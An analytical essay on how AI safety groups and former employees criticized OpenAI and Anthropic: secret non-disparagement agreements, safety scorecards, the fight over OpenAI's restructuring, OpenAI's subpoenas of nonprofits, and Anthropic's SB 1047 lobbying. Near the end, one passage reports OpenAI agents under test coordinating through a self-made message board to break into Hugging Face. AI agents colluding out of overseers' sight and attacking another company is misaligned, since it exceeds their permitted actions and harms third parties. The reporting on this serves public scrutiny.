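OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, in April for allegedly leaking information. In a June interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He believed that his earlier memo to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason. If Aschenbrenner was right, raising concerns inside the company could also put an employee's job at risk, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

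### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Few other former employees said anything, and the contracts they had signed help to explain why. The arrangement worked in stages:

1. OpenAI gave employees part of their pay as equity. Once this had vested, meaning that they had worked long enough to earn it, they generally regarded it as theirs. It was often worth millions of dollars.
2. When someone left, OpenAI presented an exit agreement and allowed only a short time to sign it.
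3. Anyone who signed gave up the right to criticize OpenAI for life.
4. The signer also promised secrecy about the agreement, so even admitting that it existed was a breach.
5. If someone refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, OpenAI could threaten to take back the vested equity or prevent its sale.

OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024). Current employees would not normally have seen the exit agreement, so few could have considered it when they accepted a job. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, the ban on selling could leave a former employee with equity they could not turn into money.

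The scope of the clause against interfering with OpenAI's business is less certain. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* originally read it as banning almost anything that might harm the company. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it only prohibited taking business relationships away from the company. The post, which was not written by lawyers, acknowledged that he might be right.

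Hilton also gave the clearest first-hand account of why a departing employee signed. He wrote that when he left, a little over a year earlier, he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity.

On LessWrong, a participant in *OpenAI Fallout* was shocked that nobody before Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and attributed this to greed. Another asked whether people would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that few would read, especially if they assumed the contract was standard. That is a reasonable defense of an individual signer, but the secrecy clause made it harder to find out whether the terms were standard, because former colleagues could not discuss them. The contracts did not bind everyone who left. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, said he had no non-disparagement obligation.

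### How the agreements came out, and what OpenAI changed

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the exit agreement. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published on 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's public complaint, she described the agreement's terms and explained how it kept former employees quiet.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported on more company documents in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Altman had signed some of the documents that gave OpenAI power over vested equity, which made his claim not to have known harder to believe. He might have signed without reading them closely, but he was still responsible for the policy.

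OpenAI began revising its exit documents and publicly released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee described being released from the promise not to criticize OpenAI, then realizing that the secrecy clause still barred them from saying the promise had existed. They spoke about the agreement only after asking OpenAI for permission and receiving it. Someone less persistent might have stayed silent without disagreeing with the critics.

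The contracts change how to interpret former employees' silence before 2024. Suppose that half of all departing employees think OpenAI is behaving badly, and that 60% of those would say so if they were free to. The chance that a former employee who says nothing is privately critical is then about 29%. If a contract reduces that 60% to 2%, the chance is nearly 50%, so an outsider learns almost nothing from the silence. Safety groups that didn't know about the contracts could easily have been reassured by it.

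The agreements therefore explain part of former staff's silence, independent of friendship, grants or shared beliefs. They may also have made some safety groups quieter, since several employed former OpenAI staff, such as Hilton, who had moved to the Alignment Research Center. But the agreements did not bind the organizations themselves, so Open Philanthropy could still have criticized OpenAI.

Piper, writing for Future Perfect, a section of Vox with roots in EA, uncovered OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. No safety group had done so, although someone had asked Karnofsky about them in 2022. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements.

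### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies knew far more about their systems' risks than they were required to disclose. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow, because those laws mainly covered illegal conduct and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

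The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies would not use contracts or threats to vested pay to stop criticism about risk. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would let staff discuss risks openly as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not punish anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that, once a good anonymous channel existed, employees should try it before going public.

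Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two came from Google DeepMind, and one of them, Neel Nanda, had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Nanda was the only person who signed by name while working at one of the companies. The three outside endorsers, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had no job at any of the companies to lose.

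The text accuses no particular company, so it isn't strictly public criticism, although readers probably noticed that most of the signatories came from OpenAI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already created an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on the committee, so it could hardly replace the independent body the signatories wanted, at least for complaints about him.

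Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the whistleblowers with Frances Haugen at Meta and with Google's AI ethics team after the company fired the researcher Timnit Gebru. Those episodes had little to do with EA. Employees at many technology companies become critics when commercial work starts to take priority over the reason they joined, so EA ties aren't needed to explain why people left OpenAI and spoke up.

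### One researcher's scorecard

Stein-Perlman had launched AI Lab Watch shortly before Leike resigned. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the website as an unfunded, one-person project with no ties to any organization. He listed actions labs could take to reduce extreme risks, then scored each lab on them using public information. He grouped the criteria and weighted them by importance and by how much they revealed about a lab.

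One reader thanked him for doing something that people had long discussed but "nobody was willing to go through the pain" of doing. This suggests a cause of missing criticism other than fear or loyalty. Judging companies systematically takes months of tedious work, and somebody has to be willing to do it.

He rebuilt the site in May 2025. The table combines the scores for three labs from Stein-Perlman (2025) and a later copy of the site by Stein-Perlman:

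| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 44% | 29% | 34% |
| Preparing for models that deceive their developers | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% |
| Protecting models from theft | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning for dangerous abilities | 14% | 26% | 0% |

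OpenAI scored below Anthropic in every category, but Anthropic scored at least half marks in only one. Stein-Perlman had also criticized Anthropic in a May 2024 post arguing that its Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless.

The percentages look more exact than they are. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and regarded the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as better than any existing substitute, but acknowledged that many scores and weights were his own judgment calls.

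The project never found a large audience. Stein-Perlman had wanted attention, but realized weeks before the launch that he wasn't on track to get it. He asked for help finding an institution to host the site, and expected a well-known organization to produce a simpler scorecard soon, with recognized experts as judges. In September 2025 he stopped maintaining the site, though he left open the possibility of returning or handing it over. That month he also published the last of the 20 newsletter issues listed by Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*. In it, he judged that all the leading American AI companies opposed strong regulation to some degree.

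The Future of Life Institute did much of what he had predicted. It published a safety index with expert graders in 2024, and it graded eight companies in another edition in December 2025. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few of the grades were above a C. The work had moved from one unpaid person to an established organization that could attract press coverage.

### Did the safety groups themselves change?

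Individuals seem to have become more outspoken in 2024, judging by the burst of posts from mid-May on Muehlhauser's list. The official record of a few organizations shows a more uneven change:

| Organization | Before May 2024 | After May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Published a mild disagreement with OpenAI in 2017 | Staff criticized labs in personal posts |
| Future of Life Institute | Called on all labs to pause training in March 2023 | Graded named companies on safety |
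| Encode | Called for three US policies in October 2023 | Filed a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI |
| PauseAI | Campaigned to stop development | Continued the same campaign |

In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours narrowed its OpenAI listings to jobs it considered relevant to safety or security, but kept the company on its job board.

The Future of Life Institute and Encode moved from making general demands to judging particular companies. PauseAI had been confrontational from the start. The only evidence of a change at Open Philanthropy is about what its staff felt able to say. These four organizations are too few to represent the whole field, and two of them already wanted to restrain the labs in 2023.

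Forceful criticism came before May 2024, which is the main objection to calling that month a turning point. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people signed its open letter. Leahy and Alfour attacked Anthropic's scaling policy later that year. *Decoding Intentions*, an official publication, had faulted OpenAI before the board crisis. EA Forum members had also been arguing about OpenAI for some time.

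ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a good explanation for the growth of public campaigning in 2023, because it gave critics an audience and made fast progress easy to see. But ChatGPT had been out for about 18 months when Leike resigned, so its release can't explain a burst of criticism of OpenAI in May 2024.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center hoped to make such fears easier to voice, and it probably succeeded. But Altman and Amodei signed too. People could endorse the statement without criticizing OpenAI or Anthropic, and the signatures may even have made the two men look like allies.

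The loss of EA's influence on OpenAI's board fits the idea of tactical silence better. Safety groups had less inside influence to protect after November 2023, so one would expect criticism to rise soon afterwards. Muehlhauser's list contains only two posts from the next five and a half months, but his colleague wasn't trying to cover that period. The backlash against EA may also have made people cautious, even though they had less reason to be.

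The departures explain the timing of the burst in May better than any of these, because they brought out new facts about the superalignment team and the exit agreements. But there was other news in the same few weeks. Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, DeepMind published a safety framework that Stein-Perlman called "weak and unambitious", and companies made new voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul.

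The burst of posts in late September 2024 is harder to attribute to the spring's departures. That week OpenAI's chief technology officer resigned and news emerged that the company planned to remove its business from nonprofit control. California's governor also vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. The bill and the restructuring plan gave safety groups specific proposals to support or fight, so they could now officially oppose OpenAI without judging whether Altman had lied to his board.

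## Who has opposed OpenAI openly since then, and what has it cost them?

OpenAI published the details of its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. Since 2019, a nonprofit had controlled the company that built and sold OpenAI's models, and investors' profits above a fixed cap belonged to that nonprofit. OpenAI now wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and run charitable projects in health care, education and science, but would no longer control it.

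Safety groups could oppose this plan more easily than they could have defended the directors who fired Altman. They didn't need a source inside the company, because OpenAI's charter and Altman's testimony to Congress described the safeguards that the plan would remove. Two state attorneys general also had the power to intervene.

### The campaign against the restructuring

Within two days, Encode filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's request that a federal court block the conversion. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Encode (2024) argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a technology that OpenAI expected to transform society. It also wanted to preserve the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and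 Stuart Russell issued statements in support.

The judge refused to block the conversion. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she considered it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, but she offered a faster trial because of the public interest. She later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees, saying it would not help her analysis.

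Encode's *Donate* page lists funders including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and foundations with no particular interest in AI risk. Encode refuses money from companies and from executives at the leading labs, but accepts donations from the labs' ordinary employees. It has an indirect tie to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but there is no evidence that he was involved in the brief.

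In April 2025 a broader group, campaigning as Not for Private Gain (2025), wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. It asked them to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. The group compared the proposal to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. It also accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests, breaking its promise of computing power to the superalignment team, and lobbying privately against regulation it claimed to support.

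Their objection was specific to OpenAI. In a footnote, the signatories wrote that a commercial company could in principle build such AI responsibly, but that OpenAI had committed to a higher standard and benefited from being a charity. Anthropic began as a company, so nobody could accuse it of abandoning nonprofit control, and it would be unfair to call the lack of a similar campaign against it favoritism.

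Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine former OpenAI employees among the letter's more than 30 signatories. The published list has ten, including Page Hedley, who worked there in 2017 and 2018. Only two groups signed as organizations, the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project, and neither grew out of EA. Two people from Encode signed as individuals and listed their affiliation, as did Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a small legal nonprofit. Green-Lowe ran his organization and Whitmer had founded his, so their signatures were close to official statements. It is unclear who, if anyone, paid for the letter.

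Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, METR, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are all missing from the list. So is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk. Their absence is weak evidence of reluctance to criticize OpenAI, since the organizers may never have asked them to sign. The Future of Life Institute had already graded the labs publicly, and PauseAI, an open critic of OpenAI, did not sign either.

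Open Philanthropy's absence from the signatories is the most striking. The signatories put total donations to OpenAI's nonprofit at $130.5 million, about 23% of which came from Open Philanthropy if the total includes its $30 million grant. One argument against the plan was that a charity must use donations for the purpose they were given for, and few could have made that argument with more authority than such a large donor. Open Philanthropy's staff may have objected privately or thought the plan acceptable. They may also have worried that criticizing OpenAI would look like a favor to Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy was the main adviser to Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic. These are guesses, but the last one shows how money tied to Anthropic could make a group quieter about OpenAI.

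Much of the opposition came from outside the AI safety field. The San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, led nonprofits, labor leaders and other foundations in a separate petition to California's attorney general. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its planned changes.

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files" in June. It covers broken safety commitments, threats to departing staff and directors' possible conflicts of interest, and draws on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. In the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group's director, Sacha Haworth, said that OpenAI's chief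 executive, Sam Altman, had "repeatedly lied to board members".

The publishers of the OpenAI Files told reporters that they had received no support from Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The Midas Project also refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, said it had brought in less than $75,000 in the previous year. On an earlier fundraising page, Johnston wrote that he would consider closing the project or changing its direction if he saw no clear impact. Like Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, the Files were largely the tedious work of one person, which much richer organizations had not done.

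### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Not for Private Gain campaigners called this a possible step in the right direction but wanted to see the details. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for not objecting. The table shows the most important changes, as set out in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

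| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission takes priority over profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit controls the company | Yes | No | It can veto safety and security decisions, and it appoints the company's directors |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI promises to stop competing and assist a safer rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, though not in the company's founding certificate |
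| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

A committee of the nonprofit's board can now order OpenAI to hold back a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. But all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so those directors have to represent both the public and, in part, shareholders. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any year.

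The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. At that valuation, the 9% to 19% under discussion earlier would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, so the nonprofit did better than under that proposal. But it lost its claim to profits above the cap, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI became as rich as its founders hoped. The campaigners also disliked the nonprofit's right to extra shares because they feared it would tempt the nonprofit to favor speed when the public needed caution.

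Hedley and cosignatories from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology concluded that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. It is unclear how much the campaign contributed, because the attorneys general had their own legal duty to protect charitable assets. Still, the groups got some of the specific changes they had asked for, though many in EA had long doubted that public pressure on a lab could achieve anything.

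### OpenAI's subpoenas

By the time of the settlement, OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from many of its opponents. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that a man knocked on Johnston's door in August to serve papers. Johnston was away and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the Midas Project and one for himself.

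At least seven nonprofits received them:

- the Midas Project
- Encode
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Future of Life Institute
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō, which campaigns against the conduct of large companies
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

Besides asking whether Musk had paid the groups, OpenAI asked the Midas Project for every source of its funding, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents and messages about OpenAI's governance. It asked Encode for communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that the group had worked on. OpenAI reportedly asked the legal nonprofit about two other California bills, including one that might have stopped the restructuring.

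Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons on X. He wrote that Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that several organizations had opposed the restructuring at the same time, which raised questions about their funding and whether they were coordinating. He said OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode mainly because Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. The Decoder reported that he also told critics it was standard to have a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena. OpenAI was already suspicious of Musk, and it keeps a web page accusing him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries.

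A narrow question about Musk's money would have been reasonable, at least for Encode. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded one, and joked that if Musk was his funder, Musk was being very thrifty. But it is hard to see how Encode's work on a state safety law could reveal a link to Musk, whichever side OpenAI had taken on the law. (Kwon said OpenAI had only offered comments on it, while Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the company had fought it.)

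The suspicion was even less plausible for some other recipients. Ekō had put up a billboard in Times Square showing Musk in a crown, and said that before the subpoena arrived it had told OpenAI about its campaigns against him. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI could reasonably have wanted proof, but it already had public evidence that some of its targets were unlikely to be Musk's allies.

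Lawyers disagreed about OpenAI's motive. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the case. Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that OpenAI could have forced Calvin to answer questions under oath for a day but had only asked for documents, which suggested it really was looking for a connection. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's past plans for the company said the court was reconsidering that permission after seeing how much OpenAI was demanding.

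The Tech Oversight Project co-published "The OpenAI Files" but had not reported a subpoena by October. If OpenAI had only wanted to punish its harshest critics, it would probably have subpoenaed this group too.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected. He wrote in a personal post on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He thought Musk really was out to get OpenAI, but that the company must not become a "frightening power". It was a rare case of a senior employee publicly criticizing a lab's treatment of its opponents while still working there.

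### Did anyone fall silent?

Johnston suffered the most concrete harm. After the subpoena, he tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project, but every insurer refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He told Field that making a group uninsurable is "another way of constraining speech". A large foundation could survive without such insurance, but a single lawsuit could shut down a one-person nonprofit.

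Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A group without free help would have had to pay lawyers whether it complied with the subpoena or fought it. Johnston also had to protect former OpenAI employees, because his files included confidential conversations with them. Lawyers told him he did not have to hand over everything OpenAI wanted, but a source who read about the case might still hesitate to talk to him.

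The best evidence that the subpoenas frightened people beyond the recipients is *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, an article by TechCrunch's Maxwell Zeff. Zeff wrote that many of the nonprofit leaders he contacted had asked to remain anonymous to spare their groups from retaliation. David Sacks had attacked Anthropic from the White House that same week, so some of them may have feared the government more than OpenAI. The leaders still talked to Zeff, but their anonymous comments did not count as public criticism by their organizations.

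This self-censorship comes from fear of lawsuits, not from friendship or EA money. Even a group that has never taken money from a lab's investor can fear being sued. None of the anonymous leaders is known to have abandoned a particular campaign, though outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

Most of the recipients whose later conduct is known continued their public scrutiny of OpenAI. Staff of Encode and of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology signed the verdict on the settlement in November, and the Future of Life Institute published new grades for the labs in December. In their interviews with Field, neither Johnston nor Calvin mentioned losing a donor. But OpenAI had demanded donors' names, and people who value their privacy may hesitate to fund its future critics.

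After NBC News broke the story of the subpoenas in October, OpenAI complained to the network that the reporter was on a fellowship paid for by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. One of the center's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which had itself received a subpoena, and NBC added a note disclosing the connection. Coefficient Giving also funds the center.

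The complaint was fair about disclosure, since readers should know when a group in a story helps fund the reporter's employer. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about it, and he reported no factual error in the story. Both the center and Coefficient Giving said funders have no say in coverage. If they are right, EA donors were paying for reporting they did not control, which could embarrass any lab, including one they had a stake in. Tani noted that Tarbell fellows had produced stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

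### Who could denounce OpenAI on EA's behalf?

The EA Forum post *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?* suggested that 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and leading figures such as the philosopher William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Zach Robinson could say that they did not endorse the company. It also suggested that members could sign a petition or write newspaper articles.

One commenter replied that EA "isn't one single thing with a unified voice". Another said that no organization normally takes positions for the movement, so the simplest course would be to post an open letter and see who signed. He expected some people to sign it but would not sign it himself. A third wanted EA organizations to speak out, and thought it might work better to cast Altman as a villain than to condemn AI in general. This commenter had noticed that such suggestions usually met slightly more disagreement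 than agreement on the forum.

They are right that EA has no official spokesman. A loose movement can't issue a statement the way a company can, and a statement from one office in Oxford would annoy thousands of people who never asked that office to represent them. The disagreement on the forum also suggests that some members don't want a denunciation.

But each organization has a director and can publish whatever its board allows. Encode didn't need anyone's permission to file a brief, and the Midas Project published its files without consulting the wider movement. The argument explains why there is no statement from "EA", but not why 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy didn't sign the April letter. 80,000 Hours did interview Whitmer at length on its podcast about the settlement in November 2025, which brought his criticism to its audience without the organization adopting it.

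Robinson's case was more complicated than the forum member's list suggested, because in early 2025 he was also one of Anthropic's trustees. If he had denounced OpenAI, it would have been easy to dismiss him as attacking a competitor. That was a respectable reason for restraint, but his role at Anthropic also left the Centre for Effective Altruism with a leader who was badly placed to criticize either lab.

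The table separates official statements from what people said or signed as individuals.

| | Organizations speaking officially | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Court brief, December 2024 | Encode | Hinton and Russell, in supporting statements |
| Letter to the attorneys general, April 2025 | Center for Humane Technology, Tech Oversight Project | Former OpenAI employees, academics, and staff of Encode and other nonprofits |
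| "The OpenAI Files", June 2025 | Midas Project, Tech Oversight Project | Former OpenAI employees, as sources |
| Verdict on the settlement, November 2025 | None apart from the campaign itself | Hedley, and staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology |

Most of the open opposition to OpenAI has come from small groups with little to lose from a bad relationship with the company. Differences in how willing groups were to confront companies seem to explain this better than fear does. Encode and the Midas Project seem to have been willing from early on, and no large EA organization is known to have planned a similar campaign and then dropped it. The pattern also fits an ordinary division of labor, in which advocacy groups campaign and research groups do research.

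### After the Hugging Face break-in

The dispute over the restructuring was about what OpenAI might do with its power. In July 2026, its agents clearly harmed another company when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents separately, but they found a way to set up a message board and work together, and about 700 took part in the break-in. METR and Redwood Research published their report on it in August.

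Other reactions in the EA community came from individuals. Forum members cited the break-in as a reason to worry about how the company trains its agents. In September, people at groups that Tallinn's fund supports helped spread Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. Less is known about what the advocacy groups officially asked for after the break-in and the incidents OpenAI disclosed later.

The settlement had given them a new way to press the company. The nonprofit's safety committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and the attorneys general can check whether its members put the mission first. Anyone troubled by the break-in could therefore ask the attorneys general what the committee had done about it, without joining Musk's lawsuit or needing OpenAI's cooperation. The Not for Private Gain campaigners had already warned in 2025 that part-time directors could not do the committee's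 job without their own staff.

OpenAI has treated safety groups very differently depending on the work they do. It sent campaigners subpoenas in 2025, and a year later it let researchers from METR and Redwood into its offices. A group that hopes for such an invitation has a reason not to campaign, although the researchers who accepted one obtained facts that no campaigner could have.

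## Is Anthropic criticized less than OpenAI?

Encode fought OpenAI in court, but no safety group is known to have done the same with Anthropic. In *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety*, an EA Forum member pointed out that Anthropic was also trying to build human-level AI, and asked why EA's members gave it "a pass". Someone who said they had no inside knowledge replied that many people think Anthropic is less likely than other labs to kill everyone.

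It is fairer to compare how the two labs were criticized for similar conduct than to compare lawsuits, because Anthropic never had nonprofit control to abandon. Both labs had departing staff sign secret promises not to criticize them, lobbied over the same California bill, and went back on a safety promise.

### The secret agreements

Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements became public in mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's. Oliver Habryka, who leads the nonprofit behind LessWrong, wrote on the site that he knew of them from private information. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company or reveal the promise. He had not heard of Anthropic threatening anyone's vested equity, as OpenAI had done.

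Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same discussion that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June, two weeks after Kelsey Piper's first article on OpenAI's agreements. People who had signed were free to say so, he said, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

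Habryka called McCandlish's use of the word "unclear" a lie. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, published the wording of his own agreement in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, and it supports Habryka's view that the word was inaccurate. One clause barred Nanda and the company from making "any disparaging or untrue remark" about each other, except for reports of crimes and legally protected whistleblowing. Another required both sides to keep the agreement's "terms and existence" confidential. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the agreement, so the statement could have been false without being a lie.

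| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the terms | Departing employees in general | People offered severance, and some staff outside the US |
| What refusing could cost | Vested equity, often worth millions of dollars | The severance payment |
| Did signers have to hide the agreement? | Yes | Yes, in Nanda's case |
| Who revealed it | Piper, a journalist at Vox | Habryka, on LessWrong |

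OpenAI's terms were worse. Its agreement, as quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, required secrecy "now and forever" and restricted former staff from competing with it. A startup founder in the LessWrong discussion said severance templates from a leading law firm and an investor contained clauses like Anthropic's. He thought someone who refused to sign would usually lose only a few weeks' or months' pay. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise Nanda, who considered this unusually decent.

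But secrecy made former employees' silence misleading at both companies. Anthropic's managers started changing the company's contracts after seeing the uproar over OpenAI, yet they told the public only after Habryka wrote about the contracts. Several LessWrong users complained about the delay.

Anthropic released Nanda from the agreement when he asked. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety jobs to friends. His main criticism was that it seemed willing to push the frontier of AI and speed up the race without explaining its position. He also regretted undervaluing his freedom to speak when he signed. So at least one person bound by a secret agreement had only moderate criticism to withhold.

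McCandlish had also mentioned an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the company's scaling policy. An Anthropic employee said that reports went to McCandlish, or to Daniela Amodei if the person reporting didn't trust him. A reader pointed out that someone with a complaint about Dario Amodei might not want to send it to Daniela, his sister. The employee agreed to suggest adding another board member as a recipient.

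The forum's users accused an Anthropic co-founder of lying, asked him detailed questions and demanded that the company publish more about its governance. Outside the forum, OpenAI's agreements got far more attention, including two articles in a national publication and a public apology from Sam Altman. The difference in the money at stake is enough to explain much of that gap, and a professional journalist had investigated only the OpenAI story.

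### The fight over SB 1047

In a discussion of lobbying under his post, Nanda said he expected Anthropic to support more of the policies he favored than any other lab would. Another participant disagreed, saying that "a surprisingly high number of people" at the best AI policy groups had told them Anthropic's policy work was mostly unhelpful. This account is second-hand, but it describes people who were more critical in private than in public, which would fit either tactical silence or self-censorship.

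Another participant worried that technical researchers, including Anthropic's own, tended to think policy was complicated and leave it to the company's leaders. Researchers who do this may fail to criticize bad lobbying because they don't know about it. Friendships with people at the company could make this worse if researchers get most of their information from them.

The main dispute in 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans, follow them and review them every year. As first drafted, it would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate plan before anyone was hurt. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes in a letter headed "Support if Amended".

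Mikhail Samin, who runs two small nonprofits of his own, described Anthropic's lobbying in a long EA Forum essay in late 2025. He is a hostile witness, but he quoted the company's letters. According to his essay, Anthropic wanted lawmakers to:

- let the state sue only after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent
- drop the requirement for safety plans that met state standards
- drop a new state agency that would define and enforce safety rules
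- remove protections for whistleblowers
- remove a rule on checking customers' identities, which mainly affected Amazon, an Anthropic investor

Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for anyone to know the best practices. It said that even its own policy, which its leaders had spent months writing, proved ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product launch. This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against letting a state check whether companies follow their own plans.

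Supporters of the bill criticized Anthropic. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a major safety group, publicly accused the company by name of acting in bad faith. He said one set of amendments would have sent the bill back through every committee and given each a new chance to kill it, and called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill as it stood could hurt America's competitive position, and that the company wanted to refocus it on the most advanced models.

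By Samin's count, lawmakers then fully met five of the nine requests in Anthropic's letter, partly met three, and rejected one, for more time to report incidents. Anthropic described the amended bill as about halfway between its own version and the original. It sent the governor a mildly favorable letter but did not formally support the bill, which he vetoed in September.

Samin noted that people who write to Sacramento about a bill normally put their position in the subject line. Anthropic had done so in its earlier letter but not in its last one, so the governor's staff probably wouldn't have counted it as support. He speculated that the company wanted its employees to think it had backed the bill but also wanted to be able to tell Amazon that it hadn't.

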